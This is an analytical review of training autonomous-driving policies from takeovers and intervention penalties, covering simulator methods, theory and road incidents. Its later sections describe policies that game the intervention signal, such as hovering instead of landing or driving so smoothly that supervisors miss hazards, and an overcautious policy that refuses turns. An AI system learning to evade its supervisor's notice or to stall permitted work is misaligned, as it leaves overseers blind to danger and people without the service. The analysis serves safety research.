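Recordings of real takeovers are mostly private, so many researchers create their own in simulation. TakeAD, TakeVLA and RoG-DAgger all use CARLA, the simulator in which DRARL was tested, and in all three a program called PDM-Lite takes over instead of a human. PDM-Lite reads the exact position of every road user from the simulator and follows fixed rules, so its takeovers are never affected by distraction, embarrassment or hurry, as a human driver's can be.

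The researchers can also query the program for the action it would have taken at any earlier moment. The original DAgger relied on this kind of answer, which a real takeover doesn't provide.

In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), PDM-Lite takes over from the driving policy for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs sharply from the policy's. The policy is first trained to imitate what PDM-Lite did. It is then trained on preference pairs, which match PDM-Lite's action with the policy's own most probable action, to make PDM-Lite's action relatively more likely. This second step adds to imitation by also pushing down the probability of the particular mistake the policy was about to make.

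After one round, imitation alone raised the share of test routes completed in time and without violations from 25.35% to 29.82%, while imitation and preference pairs together raised it to 34.88%. Liu and colleagues repeated the process with new takeovers, and the gains levelled off after the fourth round.

Preference pairs assume that the expert's action is the better one, which is reasonable for PDM-Lite but less so for a driver who reacts late. A technique that works with a simulated expert can be much less useful when the takeovers come from people. Ren and colleagues tried a scorer trained with similar pairs on their real takeovers, and the resulting model passed 76.31% of the scenes, compared with 81.39% for their own method on the same scenes.

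*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TakeVLA, which also uses the second before each takeover. Its model produces a short sentence about what to do, then a path that depends on that sentence. No expert was driving during the second before the takeover, so the researchers label it with only a sentence, not a path. For an impending crash, the label might begin "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model has already learned to connect words with actions, so a more urgent sentence should lead to earlier braking.

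The method then uses reinforcement learning in short reconstructions of the takeover scenes, with penalties for collisions and for straying from PDM-Lite's path. Over three rounds, the average time to collision rose by 11.76%, or 0.85 seconds.

In the first round, the warnings before takeovers raised the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds, but raised the success rate by only 0.31 percentage points. The average covers everything the car approached within 100 metres, so it can rise even if the car only leaves more room in easy situations. Counting how often the time fell below one or two seconds would measure danger better.

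Zhong and colleagues at Volkswagen's software company and the Technical University of Berlin point out that the same warning can call for very different driving depending on the situation. RoG-DAgger therefore gives the policy a specific path and speed for each moment before a takeover. It first tests each candidate plan with a rollout, a short forecast of where the car and everyone else would go.

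In those forecasts, the chance of a good correction falls quickly as a collision approaches. Of the plans PDM-Lite made in roughly the last second before a collision, 45% would still have ended in one. PDM-Lite mostly responds to danger by braking in its lane, so the researchers gave it more options, such as moving sideways, which reduced the figure to 31%. With these options, about 95% of the plans made 1.6 to 2 seconds before the collision would have avoided it, but only 58% of those made in the last 0.4 seconds. The exact figures are uncertain because the forecasts assume that other road users don't react. Even so, a human takeover half a second before impact may contain little worth copying, even if the driver has good reflexes.

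Taking over too early causes a different problem, because the policy never reaches the difficult situations it most needs to learn from. RoG-DAgger leaves the policy in control while ordinary braking would still prevent a collision. PDM-Lite takes over when braking is no longer enough but another manoeuvre would still work. A company could not ask its customers to time their takeovers this way.

Zhong and colleagues also discard the moments before a collision if the road user responsible wasn't visible to the policy's camera. Otherwise the policy would learn to brake for no visible reason. Real takeovers can cause the same problem. For example, a driver may pull over after hearing a siren. If the model's only sensors are cameras and laser scanners, its training data would show a car stopping on a clear road.

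All three methods use the same test, Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. Its driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Method | Training signal for the time before a takeover | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeAD (Liu and colleagues) | None | 61.82 → 71.39 | 25.35% → 40.83% |
| TakeVLA (Gao and colleagues) | A warning in words | 84.79 → 89.72 | 64.84% → 73.73% |
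| RoG-DAgger (Zhong and colleagues) | A path and speed tested by a rollout | 85.98 → 90.11 | 65.15% → 73.29% |

TakeAD started from a much weaker model, so its larger improvement doesn't make it the better method. The clearest evidence for training on data from before a takeover comes from an experiment in RoG-DAgger. When the researchers left out that data and trained only on what PDM-Lite did after taking over, the success rate fell by 5.56 percentage points. This agrees with what Ren and colleagues found with real drivers.

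RoG-DAgger also succeeded on 63% of the routes in a test with objects and situations it hadn't trained on, compared with 55% for the published version of the original model. But it depends on knowing where every road user is and on running the policy until it fails, so Zhong and colleagues list its reliance on the CARLA simulator as a limitation.

### A road test without human corrections

No one has published road results for any of these methods after training on takeovers. The closest evidence comes from *World Engine*, in which Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with Huawei on a driving system that runs in more than a million vehicles. They used recordings from ordinary driving but didn't train on human corrections.

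Their program replays recorded scenes with the current model's plan in place of the human's driving. If the plan would make the car hit something or leave the road, the program rebuilds the scene as a realistic simulation and creates variations in which the other vehicles behave differently. It then trains the model in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, comfort and progress.

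This search finds dangerous plans without waiting for anyone to take over. It misses faults that don't make the car crash or leave the road, such as a wrong turn, though a takeover would reveal them. It also can't find kinds of danger the fleet has never recorded.

On a public dataset, *World Engine* supports the view that copying good driving in rare situations isn't enough. The original model succeeded in 73.66% of the difficult scenes. Training it further to imitate human driving in such scenes raised this only to 74.51%, while the full method reached 88.89%. One intermediate version reached 87.20%, but its progress score fell from 46.71 to 32.49, so it probably avoided some collisions by hardly moving.

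For the production system, the researchers started with a model trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, the additional training reduced collisions with vehicles cutting in by 45.5% and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. Collisions with moving road users in ordinary scenes fell by 13.2%, which is some evidence that improving the model in rare situations didn't make it worse in common ones.

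The team then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The new model had no disengagements, and the original had one. In that case, a car in the next lane began to merge without noticing the test car. The original model started to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the new model adjusted its speed early and passed without either car having to swerve.

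The road test shows that the new model can drive these routes, but not that it needs fewer interventions than the old one. If both versions needed an intervention every 200 km on average, the new one would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without any. For a test to have a good chance of detecting that the rate had halved, each version would have to drive roughly 9,000 km, which a hundred test cars could cover in a day.

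## Using each takeover as a penalty

Engineers can train a driving policy on the fact that someone took over, without copying what the driver did next. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Penalizing the takeover teaches the policy to avoid such situations rather than to brake late. This method also requires less of the driver, since people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

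### Minus one for every takeover

The takeover penalty is a reward of minus one for the step just before a person takes over, and zero for every other step:

- r(t) = −1, if a person takes over right after step t
- r(t) = 0, otherwise

This rule alone would blame only the last action, which may not be the one that caused the trouble. Reinforcement learning spreads the blame by scoring each action on everything that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. The total is called the return:

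G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1. Suppose a car makes five decisions as it comes up behind a cyclist, and the driver takes over after the fifth. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Step | What the car does | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps its speed as the cyclist comes into view | 0 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Keeps its speed | 0 | −0.73 |
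| 3 | Starts to pass without moving out | 0 | −0.81 |
| 4 | Gets too close | 0 | −0.90 |
| 5 | Brakes | −1 | −1.00 |

Braking gets the largest penalty, although it was the car's only sensible action. Correcting this requires many recordings. If cars that kept going from the same position led to more takeovers than cars that braked, the recordings show that braking is the better choice at step 5. If cars that slowed down at step 2 mostly continued without a takeover, they show that keeping speed there was a mistake.

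The discount factor determines how much of a penalty is assigned to earlier actions. Luo and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 and controlled a robot arm ten times a second. With these settings, an action three seconds before the penalised step receives 74% of the penalty, and one six seconds before it receives 55%. An action a minute before receives only 0.2%, so a car that missed its exit because it chose the wrong lane a minute earlier would learn very little about lane choice from the penalty.

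### A robot that learned to stay on the pavement

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements using only its camera and a record of when a person had disengaged it. The person followed with a remote control and disengaged the robot if it hit something, drove into the street or turned into a driveway. The person then steered it back onto the pavement and let it continue.

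LaND doesn't calculate returns. It trains a network to predict disengagements, and the robot then looks for steering that avoids them:

1. The planner generates thousands of possible sequences of steering commands.
2. For each sequence, the network uses the current camera image to predict the probability that the robot will be in a disengaged state at each future step.
3. The planner settles on a sequence with a low total cost. The robot carries out the first command, takes a new image and starts again.

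The cost of a sequence is

cost = Σ d(h) + α · Σ (a(h) − g)²

where d(h) is the predicted probability of disengagement at step h, a(h) is the steering command and g is the direction of the destination. The weight α sets how much the destination matters. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero, and the robot drove with no aim except to avoid disengagement.

In training, once a robot is disengaged, it counts as disengaged for the rest of the sequence, whatever it does next, so an earlier disengagement carries a larger penalty. In an eight-step sequence, a disengagement with probability 1 carries a penalty of 6 if it happens at the third step and 1 if it happens at the eighth.

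The researchers collected 17.4 km of driving in six hours. It contained 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres. They then tested three methods, all trained on these recordings, on 2.3 km of pavement that the robot had never seen:

| Method | Average distance before a disengagement |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Imitation learning | 13.4 m |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 per disengagement | 2.0 m |

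Imitation had an obvious handicap because it learned nothing from mistakes. The researchers had removed the last two metres before each disengagement from its training data so that it wouldn't copy the mistakes made there.

The method in the bottom row used exactly the reward described above and did worst, which raises doubts about the takeover penalty. But it had the same information as LaND, so the penalty can't fully explain the poor result. The method was designed to learn from its own new attempts, but here it had to learn from fixed recordings. Kahn and colleagues also had to rebuild it without the original code, and they acknowledge they couldn't reproduce the competing methods perfectly.

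LaND also improved with practice. The robot drove 1.3 km of new pavement and averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements. After further training on that drive, it averaged 218.3 metres on the same 1.3 km. This doesn't show how much the robot would have improved on a new street, which is what matters to a fleet.

### Learning from a supervisor who drives badly

Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, applies the penalty with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps the supervisor's corrections in the training data as examples of what each action leads to, but it doesn't reward the policy for copying them.

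This allows the policy to become better than its supervisor. A passenger who has never learned to drive can still tell that the car is too close to a lorry. To study such cases, the researchers gave their simulated supervisors two separate skills: a policy for making corrections, which could be terrible, and a value estimate for judging how good an action was. A supervisor was likely to step in when

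value(supervisor's action) > value(policy's action) + δ

where δ is how much worse the policy may do before the supervisor objects. The supervisors also made errors. At a typical setting, they overlooked 5% of the mistakes and interrupted 5% of the acceptable actions.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, D) + δε / (1 − γ)

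D is the shortfall of the supervisor's own policy, and J is the shortfall of the policy the supervisor judges against. The last term grows with the supervisor's tolerance δ and with ε, which measures how often the learned policy acts differently from those two policies. The corresponding limit for DAgger, which learns from the corrections, contains D but not J. A supervisor who drives badly but judges well can therefore teach more through penalties than through corrections.

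The theorem requires supervisors to be right more often than wrong about when to intervene. The proof also assumes that supervisors step in whenever the policy falls noticeably short of the standard, even if they would have done no better themselves. The supervisors in the experiments were less strict.

The main experiments used a simulated hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. A score of 100 matches a very good reference policy. These are the results with the weakest supervisors, next to HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections:

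| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The timing of interventions can matter a lot. With the same weak supervisor, the walker's score fell from 103 to 19 when the interventions came at random. The hopper still scored 75 with random interventions, even though they carry no information about mistakes. Something else must have helped, possibly the 50 recordings of skilled hopping that the researchers put into the training data at the start.

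RLIF's advantage over imitation can disappear when the supervisor is good. With the best walker as supervisor, RLIF scored 109, and a version of HG-DAgger with very frequent random interventions scored 113.

Luo and colleagues also worsened the supervisor's judgement while keeping the weak walker's corrections the same. The score fell from 103 to 67 with a mediocre judge, and to 34 with a poor one. This result should worry a car company most, since owners who take over because they are embarrassed or in a hurry are poor judges in this sense, however well they drive.

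A human supervised the last two tasks, which used a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, about 20 minutes in all, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials. After seven rounds on the other task, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. One operator who watches a robot arm closely for 20 minutes is probably much more consistent than hundreds of thousands of car owners.

### When the best policy never triggers an intervention

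A company would probably combine the takeover penalty with rewards for progress and comfort. The policy might then learn to provoke a takeover if it could collect enough reward first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) shows when this can't happen.

Their supervisor is a program with a backup policy, such as one that brings a robot to a stop. It intervenes when

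risk(proposed action) − risk(backup policy's action) > η

Here, risk is an estimate of how likely the robot is to reach an unsafe state if the backup policy controls it from the next step on. The difference between the two risks is called an advantage, and η is the extra risk the program allows. In training, an intervention ends the run with a penalty of −1, and the policy collects no further reward.

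Wagener and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never triggers an intervention, provided that every state has at least one action the supervisor would allow. If a policy sometimes triggers an intervention, it can be changed to take an allowed action in those states instead. The changed policy avoids the penalty and can still collect later rewards, none of which are negative. It therefore scores higher, which means the original policy wasn't optimal.

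Their rule meets the condition automatically. The least risky action in any state can't be riskier than the backup policy's action there, so the supervisor always allows it.

The guarantee fails when a supervisor objects to every available action. Suppose a policy can earn one point by entering a state where an intervention is certain, or earn nothing by staying out. If the intervention comes 100 steps later and the discount factor γ is 0.99, discounting shrinks a one-point penalty to 0.37. Entering is worth 0.63 points, so the optimal policy enters. A larger penalty would fix this example, but for any fixed penalty, a long enough delay makes entering worthwhile. Very large penalties can also make training unstable.

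A car might face the same choice before a blind bend. Overtaking there saves time, but if a lorry appears, the driver will take over no matter what the car does next. Drivers who react late create many such situations, because by the time they intervene, the car has no acceptable action left.

An experiment by Wagener and colleagues suggests how this could go wrong. A simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. One supervisor checked only the height that the next action would produce. The robot never left the range during training, but it was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the supervisor. They think this was probably because the supervisor sometimes left the robot with no allowed action. Robots trained with supervisors that looked several steps ahead stayed safe on their own.

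Overcautious supervisors can also make the learned policy worse. If the best policy would itself trigger an intervention with probability P, the learned policy may fall short of it by as much as 2P/(1 − γ), plus any error from imperfect training. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most one point per step, no policy can score more than 100. A 1% chance of interrupting the best policy could then lower the learned policy's score by up to 2 points. At 50%, the limit on the shortfall reaches 100 points, so it no longer guarantees any minimum performance.

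### What the supervisor has to notice

Wagener and colleagues keep the ordinary reward for doing the task, but in LaND's experiments and in RLIF, the policy's only objective is to avoid interventions. Kahn and colleagues explicitly assume that a robot that learns to avoid disengagement will also do its job.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, point out that this holds only if the interventions carry enough information to single out the right behaviour. If a supervisor steps in at every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids interventions. If the supervisor objects to just one bad action in one place, a great many policies avoid them, including useless ones. (Their own method, RIFT, therefore also keeps the new policy close to an earlier one.)

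The pavement route Kahn and colleagues used came close to the ideal case. It had no junctions, so hitting things, entering the street and turning into driveways were almost the only ways to fail. The planner controlled only the steering, so the robot couldn't avoid disengagement by standing still.

A driver would have to do much more to give a car equally complete information. They would have to take over for every fault that matters, including a missed exit or a long hesitation at an empty junction, and leave the car alone when it drives well. They would also have to act while the car still had a better option. And the car would need some way of driving that never prompts a takeover, which may not exist if the driver dislikes both being overtaken and driving fast.

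### From small robots to road vehicles

The results for LaND, RLIF and advantage-based intervention come from simulators, a robot arm and a pavement robot. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles.

The H-DSAC method uses the human's correction as well as the penalty. When the human overrides the vehicle, the method assigns a value of −1 to the vehicle's action and +1 to the human's. It then passes discounted values back to earlier steps, including those where nobody intervened.

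The vehicle started with an untrained policy and drove for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or just under three hours. At first it moved almost at random, and people took over often. The takeover rate then fell, but jumped at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could finish the route without a takeover. It also handled a parked vehicle and a busy junction on a second route, although Li and colleagues don't report how many test runs it made.

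The jump at 50,000 steps came from harder traffic, since nothing suggests that the policy suddenly got worse. A company that sends its cars into a new city could see the same jump.

In a driving simulator, H-DSAC reached the destination in 83% of test drives, compared with 30% for HG-DAgger, and needed less than half as much human driving. But it averaged 0.31 crashes per drive. An earlier method that also gives values of −1 and +1 reached 80%, so H-DSAC's additions raised the success rate only slightly.

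Researchers working on production cars use the penalty more cautiously. Ren and colleagues train a scorer that penalizes the recorded path during the six seconds before a takeover. Unlike a discounted penalty, this one is the same size throughout those six seconds and doesn't apply any earlier. The driving model only imitates the paths the scorer picks and never receives a reward or penalty itself.

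In TakeVLA, takeovers only supply the scenes for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues penalise collisions and distance from the expert's path, so a policy can't improve its score just by making a supervisor less likely to step in.

There seems to be no published test through 2026 of a road vehicle trained on the takeover penalty alone. The campus vehicle comes closest, but it was a single vehicle learning from people who were there to train it.

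## When avoiding takeovers differs from driving safely

A car can provoke fewer takeovers without becoming safer. It might avoid manoeuvres that worry people, drive in a way that passengers enjoy, or make mistakes that the person in the driver's seat doesn't notice. If the only reward is a penalty for takeovers, training reinforces these behaviours just as it reinforces good driving.

### Many policies that nobody interrupts

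Pronovost and colleagues showed the problem in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently in a landing area. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stepped in whenever the craft was close to the ground and falling too fast. The researchers trained a policy with RLIF, whose only reward is the penalty for interventions. The policy learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so the craft didn't land.

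A gentle landing would also have avoided every intervention, so under this rule it earns the same perfect score as hovering. Separate runs of RLIF produced noticeably different ways of flying because the penalty didn't favour any of them.

To make this exact, the researchers describe a policy by how it spends its time. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later moments counting for less. For a car, one such pair might be waiting at a junction with a four-second gap in the traffic (the situation) and starting to turn (the action). Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor steps in at that moment. The policy's intervention rate is the sum over all pairs:

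I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

The minimal-intervention set consists of the policies with the lowest possible intervention rate. If any policy never triggers an intervention, the set consists of all such policies. It excludes policies that take an action that looks harmless but makes a later intervention unavoidable, such as one that drives into a junction too fast to stop for a cyclist on the far side.

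How useful the interventions are depends on how much the policies in this set differ in quality. Let r*(s, a) be the true reward, which measures what people actually want and which training never sees. For two policies in the set, with time shares d₁ and d₂, the difference in quality is

Σ [d₁(s, a) − d₂(s, a)] · r*(s, a)

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative interventions are by the largest difference in performance between any two policies that avoid them. A small difference means that the interventions are informative, because every policy that avoids them is about equally good. In the Lunar Lander experiment the difference was large, because the policies that avoided interventions included one that landed the craft and one that never tried to land.

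A million more takeovers won't necessarily make a fleet safer. If drivers never object to a certain kind of bad driving, more takeovers from the same drivers will show more precisely what they object to, but the set of policies that avoid takeovers will still include some that drive that way. The company needs a different kind of information to rule those policies out.

No general rule for choosing from the set can replace that information. The researchers prove that if the set contains at least two policies that behave differently, then whichever policy a rule picks, another in the set would be better under some possible true reward. A company therefore has to use some knowledge of what it wants the car to do.

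They also varied how strict the supervisor was. In these experiments, it stepped in when the policy's action was worse than the best action by more than a fixed amount. RLIF did well with a strict supervisor and got worse as the supervisor became more tolerant. In another simulation, a running robot trained with RLIF moved forward, but slowly and while bouncing up and down. In a car, this kind of failure would be harder to spot than a refusal to move.

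### Staying close to an earlier policy

RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), the method that Pronovost and colleagues propose, starts from an earlier policy that already knows something about the task. In their experiments, this policy had learned by imitating demonstrations. RIFT then looks for the policy with the highest value of

Σ γᵗ · [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · D(sₜ) ]

The first term is the intervention penalty at step t, and γ is the discount factor. D(sₜ) measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in situation sₜ are from the earlier policy's, and ω is the weight on that difference. For Lunar Lander the researchers set ω to 0.001, so avoiding interventions took priority, and closeness to the earlier policy mostly decided between policies that avoided them equally well. The earlier policy tried to land, so the closest policy that avoided interventions usually landed too.

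RIFT can do more than copy. When the researchers made the supervisor object even to descents the expert would have made, RIFT learned a slower approach that neither the expert nor the earlier policy had used. If the first attempt failed, the craft circled back and tried again.

The researchers also made the supervisor unreliable. These are the shares of Lunar Lander runs that succeeded without a supervisor after training:

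| Supervisor during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in on time | 62% | 99% |
| Steps in 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Steps in 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Interrupts about 90% of good runs by mistake | 67% | 91% |
| Interrupts about 99% of good runs by mistake | 59% | 61% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for intervention | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for intervention | 20% | 95% |

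RLIF's results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences in its column mean little. RIFT held up impressively when takeovers were delayed, which matters because real drivers often take over late. Needless interventions did more damage than missed ones because each needless one ended the run, so the policy got no data on what came next.

The results for missed interventions are less reassuring than they look because the simulated supervisor had an independent chance to notice a problem at every step. If a bad descent lasted 20 steps and the supervisor had a 90% chance of missing each one, it would miss the whole descent only 12% of the time. A driver looking at a phone misses all 20 steps because the same distraction affects every step.

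Random misses also shrink every penalty by the same proportion, so the policy can still learn which actions are bad. But if drivers never notice a particular hazard, its penalty is zero. In one of the researchers' experiments, the supervisor's rules covered only horizontal flight, and RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which those rules didn't cover.

RIFT also needs an earlier policy that contains information the supervisor's interventions don't already provide. To test this, the researchers trained an earlier policy on only the intervention penalty. It succeeded in nearly 50% of runs, and RIFT made no meaningful difference. A car company could gradually run into the same problem if it trained each release mainly on takeovers and kept it close to the previous one. Later releases might then stay close to a policy that had already learned to avoid takeovers.

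The method can also fail if the code treats an intervention as the end of a run, with no rewards afterwards. When the researchers did this, the policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, even with the penalty set to zero, and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by ending the recording at the intervention but still counting an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Engineers working with cars could easily make the same mistake, because a takeover does end a stretch of automated driving.

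All of these supervisors were programs, either simple rules or calculations based on a policy that had already mastered the task. Real people may be better at catching a policy that does nothing. The people in the *Q-OIL* experiments stepped in when a robot's progress stalled, so they would probably have taken over from a hovering spacecraft too. *Q-OIL* also ranked six training methods by how well they worked with real people. A simulated supervisor that responded to stalled progress produced the same ranking, while one that judged each action separately, as Pronovost and colleagues' usual supervisor does, matched it less closely.

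This makes extreme caution less of a worry when someone is waiting for the car to move. It doesn't help with hazards that people overlook, because a car can make good progress while driving too close to a cyclist.

### A thousand left turns

Suppose a company tests three policies on the same 1,000 left turns across oncoming traffic, with a driver supervising throughout. All the numbers are invented. A hazard is a turn that would put someone in real danger unless a person stepped in, and a needless takeover is one where the car would have turned safely on its own.

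| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Turns, sometimes jerkily | Turns smoothly | Refuses to turn |
| Hazards | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Share of hazards that drivers notice | 90% | 50% | – |
| Takeovers for hazards | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Needless takeovers | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Total takeovers | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Hazards nobody notices | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Takeovers fall by 60% from A to B, while hazards rise by 20%. The hazards that nobody stops, which are the most likely to end in a crash, rise from one to six. A company that looked only at takeovers would conclude that B was a big improvement and C was nearly perfect.

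Drivers might notice fewer of B's hazards simply because B drives more smoothly. Perhaps A's dangerous turns begin with a lurch that makes the driver look up, while B starts its turn smoothly as a motorcyclist emerges from behind a van. The driver can't see the motorcyclist any earlier than the car can, and the smooth start gives no warning.

This can happen even if B isn't deceptive and has no representation of the driver at all. Training adjusts B's parameters to reduce penalties, and there is no penalty for a hazard the driver doesn't notice. If smoother driving happens to make some mistakes harder to see, training on the takeover count reinforces those mistakes along with the smoothness.

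### Refusing the turn

Policy C is too cautious. It might wait for a gap that never comes, or turn right instead and go round the block. Its takeover count stays low only if drivers are patient. If drivers got tired of waiting and took over at 5% of the junctions, C would have 50 takeovers, the most of the three policies.

Milder overcaution is harder to detect. A policy that waits for a ten-second gap when six seconds would be enough could avoid takeovers by nervous drivers without making the others impatient enough to take over. Every trip would take a little longer, and drivers stuck behind might try to squeeze past. Passengers in a robotaxi can't take over, so even a ten-minute wait wouldn't lead to a takeover.

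### Driving that supervisors like

B has 12 fewer takeovers than A, but nine of the 12 avoided takeovers were needless, so most of the improvement is unrelated to danger. The other three are avoided because drivers notice only six of B's hazards, compared with nine of A's.

Removing needless takeovers makes the car more pleasant, but it becomes a problem when what pleases the driver is dangerous. Nordhoff and De Winter describe rolling through stop signs as illegal but accepted among human drivers. Some owners took over when their cars came to a full stop, so a takeover penalty would push the fleet back towards the rolling stops that the regulator had made Tesla remove.

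Some takeovers have little to do with how the car is driving. Some drivers told Nordhoff and De Winter that they switched the automation off on unfamiliar roads because they didn't trust it there, and others said they did so because they were tired. If a driver takes over because she is entering a town she doesn't know, penalizing the car's last few actions won't improve its driving.

A takeover can itself be dangerous. In June 2026 a Tesla in Katy, Texas, reached more than 70 mph on a residential street, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB reported that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to full speed (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). A training program that treated every override as a correction would penalise whatever the software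 was doing just before the driver took over.

### Hazards that supervisors miss

Watching a machine that nearly always works is hard. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partially automated driving, explains that motorway trips give drivers very little to do, which can make them less vigilant and worse at responding to threats. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes the same difficulty for people who supervise autonomous vehicles. Their attention drifts during long routine stretches, and then they must suddenly concentrate hard when a rare hazard appears.

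In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the NTSB reports finding that even paid safety drivers can become complacent, get distracted and stop monitoring the road and the software. Nordhoff and De Winter cite their earlier research, in which some Autopilot users reported tricking the steering-wheel sensor that checks for attention, and even sleeping while the system drove.

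The most relevant experiments involve silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people brake later after a silent failure than when driving themselves. In the paper's own simulator study, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures. One happened during a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, where trees and fences hid the crossing traffic.

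Wang and colleagues compared displays projected onto the driver's view of the road. Highlighting the objects that the car had detected most improved drivers' awareness of the situation, while drawing the car's planned path built more trust. A company that chose between such displays by counting takeovers might pick the wrong one, because drivers who trust the car more may take over less, even if the other display would have helped them notice more of its mistakes.

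Simulator studies probably make supervisors look more attentive than they are on the road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people supervise a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist in every automated trial. Each trial lasted under two minutes, and the researchers had warned participants that the system might falsely detect objects, which could lead to collisions. An owner whose car makes one dangerous mistake in three months has much less reason to be ready for it.

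Crash reports show that supervisors do miss serious hazards on real roads. In May 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Avride, a company whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency had reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with the automated system driving and an operator in the driver's seat. Videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped traffic and hitting stationary objects. One person reported a minor injury.

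The safety operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes, The Next Web reported. The sample excludes crashes that operators prevented, of which there may have been hundreds, so it can't show how often operators miss hazards. Some of the 16 may have happened too quickly for anyone to react. But if nobody intervened, a model trained only on takeovers would have received no penalty for changing lanes into another car.

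Allegations against Tesla suggest how working conditions could make this worse. In July 2026, press reports described a lawsuit by Javier Medrano, a fired Tesla manager who had overseen the safety operators testing FSD in Houston. His duties included checking clips of their driving. Medrano alleges that Tesla gave him 38 operators to manage, although its own baseline was 15 per manager, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*.

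According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, Medrano also alleges that test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours a week and that he was the only manager across three shifts. He says that when a test car hit a member of the public at 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, he was so short of sleep that he handled the emergency call "while physically asleep" and gave the operator unsafe guidance. Electrek stresses that the claims are unproven, that Medrano is representing himself and that Tesla didn't respond to its request for comment.

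If the allegations are true, Tesla weakened two checks. Exhausted operators would notice fewer hazards, and an exhausted manager would catch fewer of the hazards the operators missed. None of the press reports links these conditions to a particular fault in the trained model.

The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* adds that the operators belonged to a group called the "Rodeo Team" and deliberately got cars into dangerous situations, intervening only at the last possible moment, to generate training data. Waiting shows whether the car would have recovered by itself, but an operator who waits that long tolerates a lot of bad driving, much like Pronovost and colleagues' most lenient supervisor. If the car recovers just in time, there is no takeover to learn from, even if it frightened a pedestrian.

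### Testing the remedies on the left turns

With the same invented numbers, suppose the company instead gives a policy 0.2 points for each completed turn, whether or not the driver had to help. It could also subtract 10 points for each hazard, counted by a method that doesn't depend on the driver.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per takeover | −20 | −8 | −1 | C |
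| The same, plus 0.2 per completed turn | 180 | 192 | −1 | B |
| The same, minus 10 per hazard | 80 | 72 | −1 | A |
| The same, but counting only hazards that drivers noticed | 90 | 132 | −1 | B |

A reward for progress rules out C, but B still ranks above A however large the reward is, because both complete every turn.

The hazard penalty puts A ahead of B only if it is more than six points per hazard, because B has 12 fewer takeovers and two more hazards. The penalty also makes refusing more attractive. With only 0.1 points per completed turn, A would score −20 and B −28, so C would win again. The company therefore has to set the hazard penalty and the reward for completed turns together.

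The last row matters most. If engineers count hazards by reviewing takeover recordings, they find nine for A and six for B, so B appears safer by both measures. A larger penalty only increases B's lead. A safety measure has to include hazards that the supervisor missed, or it will reproduce the supervisor's errors.

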